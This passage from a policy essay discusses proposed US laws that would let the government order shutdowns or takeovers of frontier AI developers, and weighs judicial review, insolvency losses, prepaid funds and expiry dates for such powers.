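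The bill would also make these orders the only way for the government, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could no longer use export controls for that purpose. But the clause applies only when that risk is a substantial reason for the action. It would probably not have stopped the Pentagon from designating Anthropic, because the Pentagon gave other reasons.

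Emergency orders would do little if a developer ran out of money. They could stop it from using or releasing a model, but they would not require anyone to pay the guards. The bill would also override state rules on developers' safety plans and impose a federal duty to plan for securing weights. Because *Midlantic* and section 959(b) concern state law, Congress should specify that the federal duty continues in bankruptcy.

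In September the FRONTIER Act was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and said a combined AI package could reach a floor vote in December. Any bill that does not become law by 3 January 2027 will lapse with this Congress and must be reintroduced.

Other proposals also focus on stopping models:

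- The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of systems capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Varona (2026), in *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. Developers would have to maintain ways of shutting their systems down, as WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) explains.
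- Senate negotiators have drafted a bill that would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, as Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes.
- Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wants independent audits before developers release the riskiest models. She could chair the committee next year, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*.

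### Limits on a new power

A new law would need to protect taxpayers from paying for private losses and developers from political takeovers. Existing laws give judges very different roles:

| Law | When a judge can review the action | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Dodd-Frank Title II | Before the takeover, within 24 hours | Up to five years for a bridge company |
| 2008 housing law | After the takeover, if the company sues within 30 days | None |
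| Temporary bank order | After the order, if the bank asks within ten days | Until the supervisor's case ends |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | After a final order, which can take up to 45 days | 90 days, renewable |

Officials could lock the model weights at once and defend that decision in court within ten days, since a judge could reverse it. Because selling the company, deleting a model or changing how a model answers questions can't be undone in court, officials should need a judge's approval first.

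If the company is insolvent, its shareholders should lose everything and its lenders and suppliers should bear the remaining loss, as under Title II. If the government paid the lenders and suppliers in full instead, they would have less reason to check the next developer's finances.

That rule could cause a run, because cloud companies might demand payment in advance at the first rumour of trouble. The law could reduce the risk by guaranteeing payment for computing supplied after the takeover, but not for old debts. A government might also declare a solvent company insolvent to avoid paying for it. An independent valuer should therefore check the figures, and a judge should be able to order compensation.

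The prepaid fund suggested earlier would keep taxpayers' money out of a rescue, but lawmakers may see any fund as a sign that a rescue is coming. An early Senate version of Dodd-Frank included a $50 billion prepaid fund, which senators dropped after critics called it a bailout fund. Lawmakers could address that objection by letting an AI fund pay only for guards and temporary service, with nothing for shareholders or existing lenders.

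Prepaid funds can still run short. The FDIC's deposit insurance fund had a deficit of about $21 billion at the end of 2009, and the agency had to collect three years of premiums from banks in advance. An AI fund would have far fewer contributors, so Congress should also let it borrow a limited amount from the Treasury and repay the loan from later levies.

Expiry dates can limit misuse, but they can also leave officials without a power when they need it, as the lapses of the Defense Production Act show. Congress could put a short limit on each takeover and a longer limit on the law itself. If the law ran for seven years, lawmakers could vote on renewing it in the sixth, while there was still time to fix its faults.
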